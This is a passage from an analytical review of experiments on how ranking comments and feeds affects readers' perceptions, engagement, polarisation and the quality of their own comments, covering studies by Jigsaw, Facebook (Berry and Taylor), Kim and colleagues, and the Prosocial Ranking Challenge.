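If position had no effect, each place would have received about 10% of the choices. The top place received 13.3%, and places six to ten averaged 8.7% each. On average, each step down the feed cut the odds of selection by about 6.6%.

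Personal interest had a larger effect. The odds that a participant would choose a post were 40% higher if it was on a topic they said they liked, and about 110% higher if it came from a forum they said they visited. Showing the number of upvotes and comments made no clear difference, perhaps because nearly all the posts were already very popular.

The finding that position did not change people's opinion of a post is less certain. Participants rated each post in a pop-up window that covered the rest of the feed, so they may have stopped thinking about its position. Ten positions may also be too few to create a strong impression that the last post is worse than the first.

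Posts are only a partial substitute for comments. A post in a feed shows a headline and often a picture, and people decide whether to open it. The 50 posts in this experiment also came from 36 forums, whereas comments under an article are all about the same subject, and readers can see their text without opening them. Chan and colleagues suggest that position may matter more when items are similar, which would make its effect stronger for comments. But many people read a thread from the top until they lose interest, so whether they see a comment depends on where they stop, which this experiment did not measure. Higher comments almost certainly get more attention, but the 40% difference between the top and the lower half of Reddit's feed may not apply to them.

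### Jigsaw's test of predicted quality

*Re-Ranking News Comments by Constructiveness and Curiosity Significantly Increases Perceived Respect* tested how readers react to comments ranked by predicted quality. Jigsaw recruited 500 American news readers, paid them $15 each and kept 460 after removing duplicate, rushed and faulty entries. Each person saw ten of the 556 comments on a New York Times guide to the city's best restaurants, then ten of the 1,317 comments on an opinion piece about political delusion.

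One group saw comments in the newspaper's order, which was newest first according to the study. The other three groups saw the ten comments that Jigsaw's models scored highest for constructiveness, curiosity or personal stories. Participants scrolled through a mock-up of a phone screen for a minute or two while thinking aloud, then answered questions. The mock-up had no replies or vote counts.

The table shows the average answers for the political article. Hostility is how likely people thought a new commenter was to get hostile replies, from 1 to 5. Respect is how confident they were that other commenters would treat them with respect. Respect and the remaining three measures run from 1 to 4. An asterisk marks a statistically significant difference from the newspaper's order.

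| Measure | Newspaper's order | Curiosity | Constructiveness | Personal stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hostility | 4.53 | 4.16* | 4.14* | 4.36 |
| Respect | 1.75 | 2.07* | 2.04 | 1.90 |
| Trustworthiness | 1.89 | 2.33* | 2.35* | 2.12 |
| Informativeness | 2.13 | 2.65* | 2.69* | 2.12 |
| Interest | 2.21 | 2.59* | 2.63* | 2.30 |

Ranking by curiosity or constructiveness made the comments seem more trustworthy and informative by about half a standard deviation, a substantial effect for a change of order. These two results are also the most reliable, because the researchers tested eight outcomes for this article and only these two would remain significant after a strict correction for multiple tests.

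The result for respect, which is in the paper's title, is weaker. The text reports a significant effect of the curiosity ranking but gives a p-value of .38, far above the usual limit of .05. This is probably a misprint, since a table in the appendix gives .038. Neither the effect of constructiveness (p = .08) nor the overall effect of ranking across the two articles (p = .058) was significant. Even with the curiosity ranking, the average answer was close to "not very confident", so the comment section still seemed unwelcoming.

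The constructiveness ranking also made commenters seem less unfavourable towards Republican voters, raising their perceived attitude from 2.24 to 2.62 on a five-point scale where 3 is neutral. Perceived attitudes towards Democratic voters did not change significantly.

None of the rankings significantly changed how likely people said they were to view comments on a similar article in future. For the political article, ratings on a five-point scale were 0.37 points higher with the curiosity ranking and 0.34 higher with the constructiveness ranking. With groups this small, only a difference of about half a point would have been significant, so the experiment doesn't rule out a useful effect. The personal stories ranking scored almost 0.6 points lower than the other two on this question.

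Some effects reversed for the restaurant guide. Ranking by personal stories, which had not helped with politics, raised informativeness from 2.98 under the newspaper's order to 3.29, and ranking by constructiveness raised it to 3.33. Ranking by curiosity scored 2.80, significantly below both, though not significantly below the newspaper's order. Participants' remarks suggest that the results differed because people reading about restaurants wanted recommendations. One complained that in the curiosity ranking nobody was "really giving any information". In the political discussion, some readers saw questions as a sign of critical thinking, and some found personal stories emotional or biased.

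A platform may therefore need different rankings for different subjects, but two articles are too few to show which ranking suits which subject. Everyone saw the restaurant comments first, so some of the difference between the articles could come from their order.

Participants disliked long comments, which complicates the results for constructiveness because readers could rate such comments as informative in a survey and still skip them on a real site. Difficult language may also deter readers, since PULSE Lab's *The Effects of User Comments on Science News Engagement* reports that hard-to-read comments can put people off reading the science article itself. Jigsaw did not include a ranking by length, so its experiment cannot show how much the constructiveness model improves on putting long comments first.

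This experiment relied on people's judgements instead of using the same model to rank and grade the comments. But all three researchers worked for Jigsaw, which built the models. They also compared the models only with the newspaper's order, so the results don't show whether ranking by predicted quality is better than ranking by votes or editors' picks. Participants didn't write any comments, so the experiment measured how they perceived the quality of the comments they saw, not the quality of replies.

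### How other people's comments affect what readers write

Other experiments have asked people to write comments. *Normative influences on thoughtful online participation* (Sukumaran, Vezich and colleagues, 2011) reports two experiments on a news website. In one, participants saw signs that other users were either thoughtful or careless. In the other, the site's appearance, wording and controls suggested that comments should be either more thoughtful or less so. The researchers measured the length of each participant's comment, the time it took to write and the number of relevant thoughts in it. In both experiments, participants matched the standard set by the other users or the site.

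This supports the idea that showing people better comments can lead them to write better responses. But the measures capture effort more than good reasoning. The comparison was also between high and low standards, so the difference could arise because thoughtful examples help, because careless ones do harm, or both. The second experiment also suggests that a site could encourage thoughtful comments through its design, without changing its ranking.

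The communication researchers Soo-Hye Han and LeAnn Brazeal showed 130 people either a civil or an uncivil discussion about gun control and invited them to join in. Those who saw the civil discussion wrote more civil comments and were more willing to take part. In *Surviving Comment Section*, a local radio report on the study by KSMU, Brazeal said that people tended to follow civil examples but not necessarily uncivil ones.

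A much larger experiment, reported by Kim, Guess and colleagues in *The Distorting Prism of Social Media*, found the opposite pattern. In 2018, they surveyed a nationally representative sample of 2,200 Americans. Each person saw three real Facebook posts from news outlets and wrote a comment on each. For some posts, chosen at random, participants first saw the two comments with the most likes, which Facebook often displayed prominently. The researchers used Perspective API to score toxicity from 0 to 1.

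When the most-liked comments were fairly civil, seeing them did not significantly change what people wrote. When those comments were extremely toxic, scoring about 0.9, the average toxicity of people's own comments rose from 0.21 to 0.33, or about half a standard deviation. People who said they wouldn't normally comment still had to write something, so differences in who chose to comment cannot explain the increase. But people who saw comments could reply to them, while the others could respond only to the post. Some of the increase may therefore come from people replying rudely to rude comments, rather than becoming ruder in general.

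The two experiments may have had different results because the researchers defined civility differently. In Han and Brazeal's civil discussion, participants addressed one another by name, which showed people how to behave well. A low toxicity score only means that a comment is not rude. This would explain why Kim and colleagues' civil comments had no effect, and it suggests that removing toxic comments from the top of a thread prevents harm without encouraging better behavior. The evidence on whether rudeness spreads is also mixed. Kim and colleagues list several experiments in which it did not, including Han, Brazeal and Pennington's *Is Civility Contagious?* (2018). That study found instead that when some commenters discussed the tone of a conversation, others did too.

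Kim and colleagues collected 6.5 million comments on 11,305 posts by 33 news outlets. Likes generally increased with toxicity up to a score of 0.53, which was higher than about 80% of comments scored, and then fell. Ranking by likes would therefore favour inflammatory comments over both polite and extremely abusive ones.

The real comments had an average toxicity of 0.330, compared with 0.186 for those survey participants wrote about the same posts. Kim and colleagues attribute the gap to self-selection, since frequent commenters are more partisan and more interested in politics. But within the survey, frequent commenters were only slightly more toxic than people who never comment on politics. Even people who said they posted comments on Facebook were generally less toxic in the survey than real Facebook commenters. Some of the gap probably comes from the setting, because survey participants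 have no audience to impress or opponents replying to them.

### Whether better comments bring more people in

A ranking might also affect the number of comments by changing who is willing to write. Han and Brazeal found that readers were more willing to comment after a civil discussion than after an uncivil one, but Kim and colleagues found that seeing the most-liked comments had no measurable effect on willingness, however toxic the comments were. The second result deserves more weight because the study used a larger sample and real comments on many subjects.

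Schäfer et al. (2022), in *The double-edged sword of online deliberation*, found that comments with evidence could both raise and lower readers' intention to take part. People who felt they knew more about the subject were more willing to join, so a well-sourced comment may put off readers who think they have nothing to add. Ranking expert comments at the top of a thread could therefore improve what people read but lead fewer of them to comment.

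Getting people who never comment to start is also hard. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Inequalities in online discourse* describes an experiment in which paying participants got some silent members of online discussions to contribute more, though a few people still wrote much of the content. Asking for a better tone did not get the silent majority to comment. Toxicity was already low in those discussions, so there may have been little to improve.

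### Comments that draw clicks but reduce support

All of these studies measured what people said or wrote in an experiment. Donati and Song (2026), in *Social Media Comments*, also observed behaviour on Facebook. In 2025 they worked with Color of Change, an American racial justice organisation, to advertise posts about pollution in Black communities to 1,054,015 users. Each user could see no comments, two supportive comments, two opposing comments, or one of each. The comments came from real users who had responded to an earlier campaign.

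Users had to click to open the comments. They were about 19% more likely to click when there were comments to see. As one would expect, what the comments said didn't affect this, because users couldn't read them before clicking. The content made a difference after they clicked. The table gives estimated results per 100,000 people who saw the post.

| Comments available | Reactions, comments and shares | Clicks on the link |
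|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 228 |
| Two supportive | 17 | 231 |
| One of each | 22 | 240 |
| Two opposing | 29 | 262 |

Opposing comments increased reactions, comments and shares by 45% and clicks by 15% compared with no comments, while supportive ones had no significant effect. The 45% increase amounts to only about 24 extra responses among the 265,000 people in the group shown opposing comments. The extra clicks may also have mattered little, because the visits recorded by the organisation's website did not differ clearly between supportive and opposing comments.

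The opposing comments were no more toxic than the supportive ones, so rudeness does not explain the result. Most of the extra responses supported the original post, which suggests that criticism led the post's supporters to defend it. The effects were strongest among men and in conservative areas.

Donati and Song then ran a separate survey experiment with 3,868 people to test how comments affected support for the organisation. Participants saw three posts with either no comments, supportive comments or opposing comments, and this time the comments were visible without a click. People spent 64 seconds looking at the posts without comments, and 25 to 28 seconds longer with either kind of comment. But opposing comments made people's attitudes towards the organisation and its cause less favourable, by 0.13 standard deviations. They also lowered the share of people who promised the organisation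 part of a possible lottery prize, by 5.5 percentage points from 73%. Newsletter sign-ups did not change, and supportive comments did not significantly raise support.

A platform that tested different comments under a post and kept those that produced the most activity would therefore choose the opposing ones. It would count supporters' attempts to defend the post as a success, even if the opposing comments were reducing donations to the organisation. Any ranking that treats engagement as a sign of approval has this problem. In a summary of their research, Donati and Song argue that deciding which comments to show first is a governance choice as well as an operational one, because it affects which kinds of discussion a platform amplifies.

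The result is limited as evidence about comment ranking. Donati and Song counted responses to the post, whereas many rankings count likes and replies to each comment. They also tested advertisements for a single cause, with at most two visible comments. A comment that reduces support for a post does not necessarily harm the discussion under it, since sound criticism should make readers less convinced by a weak argument. The experiment shows that engagement and support can move in opposite directions, but not that critical comments should rank lower. The two kinds of comment had about the same toxicity scores, so those scores would not have helped the platform choose between them.

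### From one exposure to a whole thread

These experiments measure immediate reactions well, but a ranking affects people repeatedly. Someone who sees constructive comments every day might come to trust a site and visit it more often, or might stop noticing the comments. A single session cannot show which of these happens, and Jigsaw's question about future visits measures only what people expect to do.

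The experiments also don't test whether commenters adapt to ranking. People wrote the comments in Jigsaw's study before anyone used its models to rank them, and participants who wrote comments in the other experiments could not gain a higher rank or likes.

Researchers often have to prevent people from influencing one another to get a clean comparison. Donati and Song automatically hid every new comment from other users, and Kim and colleagues' participants never saw what the others wrote. The experiments therefore leave out how new comments affect later ones, which matters most in a long thread. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, comments with a toxicity of 0.9 led people to write comments that averaged 0.33. If the next readers saw typical examples of these new comments, the effect might fade, because fairly civil comments did not make people more toxic. But ranking the new comments by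 likes would tend to show readers the more inflammatory ones, so the effect could continue.

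## The 2016 Facebook experiment on ranking by social feedback

In the summer of 2016, Facebook tested two ways of ordering comments on real threads, where people chose whether to comment and what to write. George Berry, a sociologist at Cornell University, and Sean Taylor of Facebook reported the results in *Discussion quality diffuses in the digital public square*. People who saw comments ranked by social feedback wrote about as many comments as people who saw the newest comments first, but their comments scored higher for quality.

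The 2016 Facebook experiment is one of the few to measure response quality outside a survey. It tested ranking by social feedback rather than by predicted quality. A model scored the comments, but its scores did not affect their order.

### How the test worked

The test ran from June 27 to August 1 on large public Pages, the profiles that companies, media outlets and public figures use to reach their followers. It covered people who mainly used English and who visited Facebook in a web browser.

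Berry and Taylor randomised pairs of one viewer and one post. Each pair had a small chance of entering the test, and if it did, the viewer was equally likely to see the post's comments ranked by social feedback or newest first. The same person could therefore see different orders on different posts, and two people could see the same post's comments in different orders. The test included 45.4 million pairs, formed from 25.9 million viewers and 6.7 million posts. Viewers who returned to a post saw the same order again unless they chose another from a menu, so the test measured the effect of the default order.

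If Berry and Taylor had randomised people, each person would have seen comments ordered the same way under every post. What people saw under one post could then have changed what they expected and wrote under the next, an effect researchers call a spillover.

Randomising posts would have caused a different problem. All the viewers of a post would have seen the same order, so the two orders would have attracted different comments over time. If ranking by social feedback led people to write better comments, the top comments in threads with that ranking would have improved partly because of how they were ranked and partly because there were more good comments to rank. With pairs, both orders drew on the same supply of comments, most of which probably came from people outside the test.

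The result is a clean estimate of what happens when one person sees one thread in a different order, but it cannot show what would happen if a site changed the order for everyone.

### How the researchers measured quality

Twenty-three professional raters judged 100,000 comments from the 5,000 largest English-language Pages. They considered each comment in the context of its post and rated it on a five-point scale.

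| Rating | Type of comment |
|---|---|
| 1 | Could make the discussion worse, such as spam, aggression or something irrelevant |
| 2 | May be relevant but does not take the conversation further |
| 3 | Keeps the conversation going with an original thought, question or opinion |
| 4 | Offers several ideas, useful new information or a new perspective |
| 5 | Makes an exceptional, in-depth contribution |

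Two raters judged each comment. Berry and Taylor used only the comments on which the raters agreed, and labelled those rated 3 or more "high quality". These made up 34.6% of the comments. Since most ratings were 2 or 3, the label mainly separates comments that continue a conversation from comments that don't. A "high quality" comment need not contain any evidence or reasoning.

Berry and Taylor trained two models to predict the label from a comment's text. The first used words, letter combinations and about 20 hand-made features, such as links, emojis, vulgar words and capital letters. It had an AUC of 0.85. The second had an AUC of 0.90, and they used it for all their results. It represented each word as a list of 300 numbers, averaged these lists across the comment, and fed the average into a small neural network.

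Averaging discards word order, so "the mayor sued the newspaper" and "the newspaper sued the mayor" get the same score. The model also can't account for a comment's relevance to the post, because its only input is the comment. Its AUC probably overstates its accuracy on ordinary comments, since Berry and Taylor had removed the ones the raters disagreed on.

These weaknesses matter less here because the model did not set the order of the comments, so Goodhart's law is unlikely to have distorted its scores much. The test also avoids the circularity in Ye and colleagues' comparison of Reddit rankings.

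### What changed

| Outcome | Social feedback compared with newest first |
|---|---|
| Average predicted quality of the top comments viewed | Rose from 0.2 to 0.45 |
| Likes that viewers gave to comments | Rose |
| Number of comments that viewers wrote | No significant change |
| Chance that a comment they wrote was high quality | 50% higher |
| Similarity between the comments they wrote and those they saw | 5% lower |

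The increase in viewed quality is surprisingly large, given that studies of other sites found almost no relationship between votes and quality. Berry and Taylor point to the common Facebook habit of posting a comment containing only a friend's name, which notified the friend about the post. Few other readers would like such a comment, and the model would score it low, so ranking by social feedback moved it out of sight. Much of the improvement may therefore have come from removing private messages from the top of the thread rather than from finding the best arguments. A site where people don't tag friends would probably gain less from this ranking.

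Berry and Taylor interpret the extra likes as a sign that people found the comments more worthwhile to read. But likes helped decide the order, so the top comments were ones other people had already liked, and new viewers could be expected to like them too.

The 50% increase in high-quality comments is relative. Comments shown newest first are roughly a sample of what people write, and they had an average score of 0.2. If that means about 20% of them were high quality, the high-quality share of the comments that viewers wrote would have risen from about 20% to 30%. This would be a substantial effect for reordering one thread, although most comments would still not have met a fairly low standard.

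### Small and large threads

A ranking has more influence when there are more comments to rank. When comments are sorted newest first, viewers see only the latest few, whether the thread contains 20 or 2,000. Berry and Taylor therefore grouped the results by the number of comments available when a viewer first saw the post.

In threads of up to 1,000 comments, likes and viewed quality rose with thread size under both orders, and so did the advantage of social feedback. In threads of more than 1,000 comments shown newest first, likes and viewed quality were lower than in threads of 301 to 1,000 comments, but viewers wrote many more comments. Berry and Taylor suggest that very popular posts attract a rush of low-quality comments, perhaps from people tagging friends.

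With ranking by social feedback, the quality of the comments people viewed stopped rising once a thread had more than 1,000 comments. The researchers suggest that a few comments may have collected so many likes that good new ones could no longer reach the top, much as in Lerman and Hogg's story rankings. Ranking by social feedback may therefore work best in threads large enough to offer a choice but small enough for new comments to overtake early favourites.

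The evidence for this is weaker than that for the overall effect, because Berry and Taylor randomised the order of comments but not the size of threads. Posts with thousands of comments differ from others in subject and audience, which could also explain why quality levelled off. Comparing the two orders within each size group avoids this problem.

### Better comments or different commenters

The higher response quality could reflect a change in who commented, with better commenters writing more or worse ones writing less. The experiment alone cannot rule this out, because it measures comment quality only for people who comment.

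Berry and Taylor looked at people who had written at least ten comments on public Pages during the 14 days before the test. They calculated the average predicted quality of each person's comments from that period, which they call historical quality, and used it to divide people into four equal groups from lowest to highest.

Berry and Taylor found that comment quality rose in all four groups, while the number of comments barely changed in any of them. If the ranking had only changed who commented, the number of comments from each group would have changed but not their quality. Berry and Taylor therefore conclude that most of the improvement came from changes in how the same kinds of people commented.

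This conclusion assumes that historical quality is a stable characteristic and that, within each group, the people who commented under one order would have written about equally well under the other. Berry and Taylor acknowledge that dividing people by some other characteristic might give a different result. They compared people with similar histories, which is less direct than comparing each person's comments under both orders. With an average of 1.8 posts per viewer, few people could have commented under both.

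The analysis leaves out occasional commenters, since ten comments in two weeks is a lot. The total number of comments in the whole test did not change significantly either, but some occasional commenters could have joined in while others dropped out.

Selection could also have occurred more subtly, if people changed which occasions they commented on without commenting more or less often. Suppose someone writes ten comments, five opinions that score 0.6 each and five friend tags that score 0.1 each, for an average of 0.35. If ranking by social feedback leads this person to write seven opinions and three tags instead, the average rises to 0.45, although neither the opinions nor the tags have improved. This shift would not show up in historical quality, because the same person writes the same number of comments. The average discussion would still be better, but not because people put more thought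 into each comment.

### Social norms and other explanations

Berry and Taylor attribute the improvement mainly to social norms, both descriptive (what people usually do) and injunctive (what people ought to do). In their example, people who see little or no litter in a place infer that nobody drops it there and behave accordingly, while people who see a lot infer that littering is acceptable. Similarly, readers who see thoughtful comments may conclude that people on that Page comment thoughtfully.

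This explanation fits the evidence that quality rose among both strong and weak commenters. Commenters on large Pages also rarely know one another, so they have to learn what is normal from strangers' comments. Sukumaran and colleagues' experiments on a news website support the same idea, because people matched the thoughtful or careless standard others had set.

Berry and Taylor did not ask viewers what they thought was normal, so they inferred the role of norms from the overall pattern of results. Facebook also showed how many likes each comment had. Readers who see a thoughtful comment with 2,000 likes learn what others approve of as well as what others write, and they may hope for likes of their own. The experiment does not separate these influences.

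#### Fewer friend tags

Seeing other people tag friends may prompt readers to do the same. *Power of Earned Advertising on Social Network Services* (Park, Sohn and Moon, 2016) examined 8.4 million comments on the Pages of ten large retailers. About 10% of the comments overall tagged a friend, but by 2014 the share was close to 50% on some Pages, including that of the clothing chain Forever 21.

Tagging on that scale could account for much of the increase in high-quality comments. Suppose that, with newest first, 40 out of 100 comments only tag a friend and none of these is high quality, while a third of the other 60 are, which makes 20 high-quality comments. If ranking by social feedback reduced the tags to 10 and raised the number of ordinary comments to 90, there would be 30 high-quality comments. That is the full 50% increase, with the share of ordinary comments that are high quality still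 at a third.

However, the number of comments stayed stable. If people had only stopped tagging friends, the total in this example would have dropped from 100 to 70, so tagging can explain the whole effect only if ordinary comments replaced the missing tags. Berry and Taylor could have tested this by repeating their analysis without comments that only tag a friend, but they did not report doing so.

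#### Imitation of style

Readers might also copy the outward features of the top comments, such as full sentences or a serious vocabulary, and the model might give their comments higher scores for these features even when the content is no better. Berry and Taylor used the same model to score the comments that people saw and the comments they wrote, so a bias towards a certain style would affect both sets of scores. Blind ratings of a sample of the new comments would have shown whether people also found them better. The team already had trained raters but reported human ratings only for the comments used to build the model.

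Berry and Taylor measured whether people used the same words as the comments they saw. Their measure, cosine similarity, is 0 when two comments share no words and 1 when they use the same words in the same proportions, with rarer words counting for more. Overall, similarity was 5% lower with social feedback, so people were not generally copying the wording of the top comments, though they could still have copied the style.

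The average change in similarity combines a rise among people in the highest quarter for historical quality with a fall among those in the lowest quarter. Berry and Taylor suggest that the best commenters responded more directly to what they read, while the weakest introduced new terms.

The same pattern could appear even if nobody changed their behaviour. Suppose one person always writes "so true" and another always writes a paragraph about taxes. Newest first shows them both several short reactions, including "so true", while social feedback shows them a paragraph about taxes. Social feedback therefore makes the first person's comment less similar to the ones they saw and the second person's more similar, although both write what they would have written anyway. Comparing each new comment with the comments that person would have seen under the other order would help to check for this. If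 people were responding to what they read, their comments should be more similar to the ones they saw.

#### An unfamiliar order

People sometimes react to a change because it is new, and the reaction then fades. It is unclear which order was new to Facebook's users in 2016. Large Facebook Pages had probably been ranking comments for years, although Berry and Taylor describe newest first as the usual order on the web. According to The Next Web's *Facebook improves its commenting system* (2013), Facebook automatically gave Pages with more than 10,000 followers a new comment system that ranked conversations. Facebook's *New APIs for Comment Replies* (2013) told developers that top-level comments "may be ranked".

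If so, newest first was the less familiar order, so the novelty of ranking by social feedback cannot explain why that ranking did better. Some of the difference could instead come from people reacting badly to an unexpected run of names and short remarks. Over time, they might get used to such comments, or they might imitate them more.

The 2013 ranking also moved up conversations that included a viewer's friends and moved down those that people reported as spam. Berry and Taylor do not list the inputs of the 2016 version. If it still favoured friends, some viewers in the social feedback group saw comments by people they knew, which would make the results less clearly about influence between strangers.

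### What a single exposure leaves out

Facebook assigned a comment order to each viewer of a post separately, so the order a viewer saw did not affect their own comment's chance of reaching other people. Because the test did not change what viewers could gain by commenting, it could not show how commenters would adapt to a permanent ranking, the subject of Ghosh and McAfee's models.

A permanent ranking would also allow improvements to build on one another. Suppose that when the quality of the comments people saw rose by 0.25, the share of high-quality comments they wrote rose by 0.10, or 40% as much. If those better comments then raised the quality of what later readers saw by another 0.10, and the same 40% carried over, the next gain would be 0.04, then 0.016, and so on, for a total approaching 0.17. But the effect could also shrink as people got used to better comments, or stop if the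 same few favourites stayed at the top. Berry and Taylor leave open how influence from one comment to the next affects a whole thread.

They also note that their measure treats a discussion's quality as the sum of its comments' quality, which ignores the range of opinions. They add that some aspects of quality may spread more easily than others. Readers may pick up a more serious tone, for example, without learning to give evidence. Facebook displays a personal photo beside each comment, which could make people more responsive to one another than on an anonymous forum.

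### Later evidence

No published study appears to have repeated the experiment on the same scale. Kim and colleagues studied a similar subject in a survey experiment with Facebook's most-liked comments, and they also found no effect on people's willingness to comment. In the Facebook data they collected, posts whose most-liked comments were toxic did attract more comments, but probably because provocative posts attract both toxic comments and more comments overall. Berry and Taylor's result on the number of comments does not have this problem because they used randomisation.

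The two studies seem to disagree about quality, possibly because they used different comparisons. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, civil comments did not make people's own comments any less toxic. Kim and colleagues compared seeing the most-liked comments with seeing none, while Berry and Taylor compared it with seeing the newest. If poor comments lower the quality of what people write and good ones leave it roughly unchanged, both results make sense, and ranking by social feedback would help mainly by hiding bad examples. Berry and Taylor had no group that saw no comments, so they could not tell whether one order raised quality or the other lowered it.

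Cheng, Bernstein and colleagues (2017) found independent evidence that bad examples do harm. In *Anyone Can Become a Troll*, they simulated an online discussion in which people were more likely to post troll comments if they were in a bad mood or had seen others trolling. The two together doubled the probability. Mood is therefore another possible explanation of the Facebook result, because irritating comments could lower the quality of readers' replies without changing their idea of what is normal. Kim and colleagues also mention anger, imitation and norms as possible reasons why toxicity spreads, but say their data cannot separate them.

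Van Dalen's *Order, order!* reports the most direct challenge, a preregistered Danish experiment from the autumn of 2020. A representative sample of 1,200 people saw 60 comments about sexism or the legalisation of euthanasia. Some saw the comments with the weakest reasoning and least respectful tone at the top, and others saw the most outspoken comments higher up. Participants then liked comments and wrote one of their own, which human coders assessed.

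Comments near the top received more likes regardless of their quality, which is another reason not to assume that Facebook's extra likes are a sign of better reading. In the euthanasia discussion, the order of comments also affected how good people thought the debate was and whether it left them irritated or optimistic, but not the quality of the comments they wrote.

Van Dalen's experiment was much smaller, so it could have missed an effect like Facebook's. A rise from 20% to 30% in the share of high-quality comments is about 0.23 standard deviations, which a study with 200 people in each group would fail to detect more than a third of the time. Unlike Facebook users, participants all had to write a comment about a serious subject, so few would have had a reason to tag a friend. Human coders also looked for good deliberation, which is a higher standard than keeping a conversation going.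 If the Facebook effect came mainly from fewer tags and throwaway remarks, it would not have appeared in this experiment.

OpenWeb, which runs comment sections for publishers, has since tested newest first against an order based on readers' reactions and on predictions of a comment's toxicity and thoughtfulness. The company reports in *"Best" Sorting* that this order raised the share of comments that passed moderation by 2%. Because the test introduced all three factors at once, it cannot show whether the predictions added anything to the social feedback.

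## Field experiments that re-rank live feeds and comments with classifiers

In the 2016 Facebook experiment, researchers used a model's scores only to measure the results. Later experiments have used such scores to change live feeds and comment threads. Researchers outside the companies do this with a browser extension, a small program that changes a web page after the platform sends it but before the user sees it. This lets them test rankings without the platform's agreement, but only on people who install the extension.

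### The Prosocial Ranking Challenge

The largest of these experiments ran during and after the 2024 American presidential election. Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) tested five alternative rankings on Facebook, Reddit and X over six months in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*. They recruited people mainly through market research firms. More than 250,000 people started a screening survey, and about 17,000 installed the browser extension. The extension randomly assigned each person to one of the five rankings or to a control group that kept the platforms' own order. Nobody's feed changed for at least the first two weeks, so the researchers could compare each person's later behaviour with a baseline.

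The main sample is 9,386 people, but the group sizes in the paper add up to 9,709. The larger number counts everyone with usable data from the extension, and the smaller one leaves out 323 people who did not complete the first survey. (A recruitment table gives 9,701 instead of 9,709, a trivial difference that the paper does not explain.)

Three of the rankings won a competition among researchers. One added posts from reliable news organisations, and another replaced political posts with ones that challenged stereotypes of Democrats and Republicans. The third replaced political posts with ones that a language model rated as likely to be valuable to both average Democrats and average Republicans, which is a predicted form of diverse approval. All three changed only posts in the main feeds, so they did not test comment ranking.

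The other two rankings also re-ordered comments, using Perspective API's bridging attributes. Stray and colleagues chose these two themselves. Jigsaw, which built the attributes, paid part of the cost, and some of its staff co-wrote the paper.

### How the two bridging rankings worked

The first ranking sorted items by B, the average of six Perspective scores: reasoning, personal story, affinity, compassion, respect and curiosity. The second also moved toxic and divisive items down:

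score = B − ½P − ½T

T is the average of the scores for toxicity, insults, threats and identity attacks. P, which covers divisive persuasion, is the average of a fearmongering score, a stereotyping score and a third score that combines scapegoating, moral outrage and alienation.

Suppose one comment tells a moving personal story but blames a whole group for it, with B = 0.50, P = 0.40 and T = 0.20. Another is milder and less interesting, with B = 0.35, P = 0.05 and T = 0.05. The first ranking puts the personal story on top. The second gives the story 0.50 − 0.20 − 0.10 = 0.20 and the milder comment 0.30, so the milder comment ranks higher.

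The team had planned to include Perspective's nuance score but dropped it because it mostly picked out long comments. They also dropped the profanity score, which flagged too much constructive content.

Both rankings were used on every page where the platform ranked posts or comments by algorithm. The extension re-ordered the first 50 posts or replies on X, the first 50 posts and all available comments on Reddit, and the first 45 posts and up to 50 comments on Facebook. It did not add or remove anything, and it left advertisements and items without text in place. On average, an item moved about 30% of the length of the list, or 15 places in a list of 50.

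This is probably the closest any published experiment has come to testing the ranking of live threads by predicted quality. But everyone in these two groups saw both posts and comments reordered, so their results cannot isolate the effect of reordering comments.

### Effects on polarisation

Affective polarisation is the difference between how people feel about supporters of their own party and supporters of the other. It concerns liking and trust, not disagreement about policy. Stray and colleagues asked participants to rate each side from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm) and to say how comfortable they were having friends from each. They combined the differences between the two sides on these questions into one index.

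The table gives the estimated effects compared with the control group. An asterisk marks results that are significant at the 5% level.

| Outcome | Bridging items up | Bridging items up, toxic items down | All five rankings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affective polarisation (standard deviations) | −0.015 | −0.042* | −0.027* |
| Reported experience (standard deviations) | −0.025 | −0.016 | −0.038* |
| Facebook (minutes a day) | −0.30 | −0.37* | −0.37* |
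| Reddit (minutes a day) | −0.19 | −0.22* | −0.20* |
| X (minutes a day) | +0.15 | +0.48* | +0.32* |

These effects on polarisation are very small. A fall of 0.042 standard deviations would move a person from the 50th percentile of the control group to about the 48th. On the 100-point scale, the average gap between the two sides was about 40 points, and the five rankings together narrowed it by 1.5 points. That estimate is significant only at the 10% level, although the effect on the full index is significant at the 5% level.

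Stray and colleagues point out that the gap has grown by about 0.6 points a year in the United States, so 1.5 points would undo around two and a half years of growth. The comparison is correct, but it makes the effect sound larger than it is, because the yearly increase is tiny next to the differences between people. The rankings had no significant effect on empathy for the other side or on support for political violence, but trust in people in general rose by 1.7 points out of 100.

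The experiment doesn't establish that promoting good comments does little unless a platform also pushes down bad ones. The difference between the two bridging rankings is within the range of chance, as Stray and colleagues acknowledge. With five rankings and eight survey outcomes, there were also 40 separate comparisons. Five passed the 5% test, but about two would be expected to pass by chance alone. The pooled result is more reliable because the team had planned it in advance and all five estimates point the same way.

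### Effects on use and experience

Participants spent less time on Facebook and Reddit and more on X. The paper presents the figures in the last column as the effect of all five rankings, but they almost exactly match a separate estimate for the two bridging rankings. The two estimates are −0.368 and −0.369 minutes on Facebook, and both are 0.319 on X. The paper doesn't explain the match. The other three rankings had quite different effects on X, where predicted diverse approval cut use by half a minute a day. A simple average of all five would be an increase of only 0.13 minutes on X. It is therefore safer to read the published figures as results for the two bridging rankings.

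On that reading, bridging cut use by about 7% on Facebook and 11% on Reddit and raised it by about 11% on X. Total time on the three sites fell by about 2%, which could be due to chance. The increase on X depended on a small group, since it disappeared when the researchers left out people who had used X for more than five minutes a week before the change. Ranking by predicted quality did not drive many people away, but the gain on X is weak evidence that it would attract them.

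The experience index measured whether people had recently learned something useful, made a meaningful connection, seen something that affected them badly, or seen something they considered bad for the world. It worsened slightly overall, mainly because of the rankings that added news or challenged stereotypes. Neither bridging ranking had a significant effect on the index, though a decline as large as the overall one remains possible.

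### What participants wrote

The extension recorded 1.2 million posts and comments by participants, which could be used to test whether seeing more constructive comments leads people to write them, but Stray and colleagues have not yet reported this. They planned to measure the toxicity of what people wrote, but left that result and the toxicity of what people saw to a companion study. They report that the total number of actions such as likes and shares fell on Facebook and rose on X under the two bridging rankings, but they do not give the number of comments separately.

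The experiment therefore shows small changes in attitudes but leaves response quality unknown, as well as selective turnout.

### Moving partisan hostility down on X

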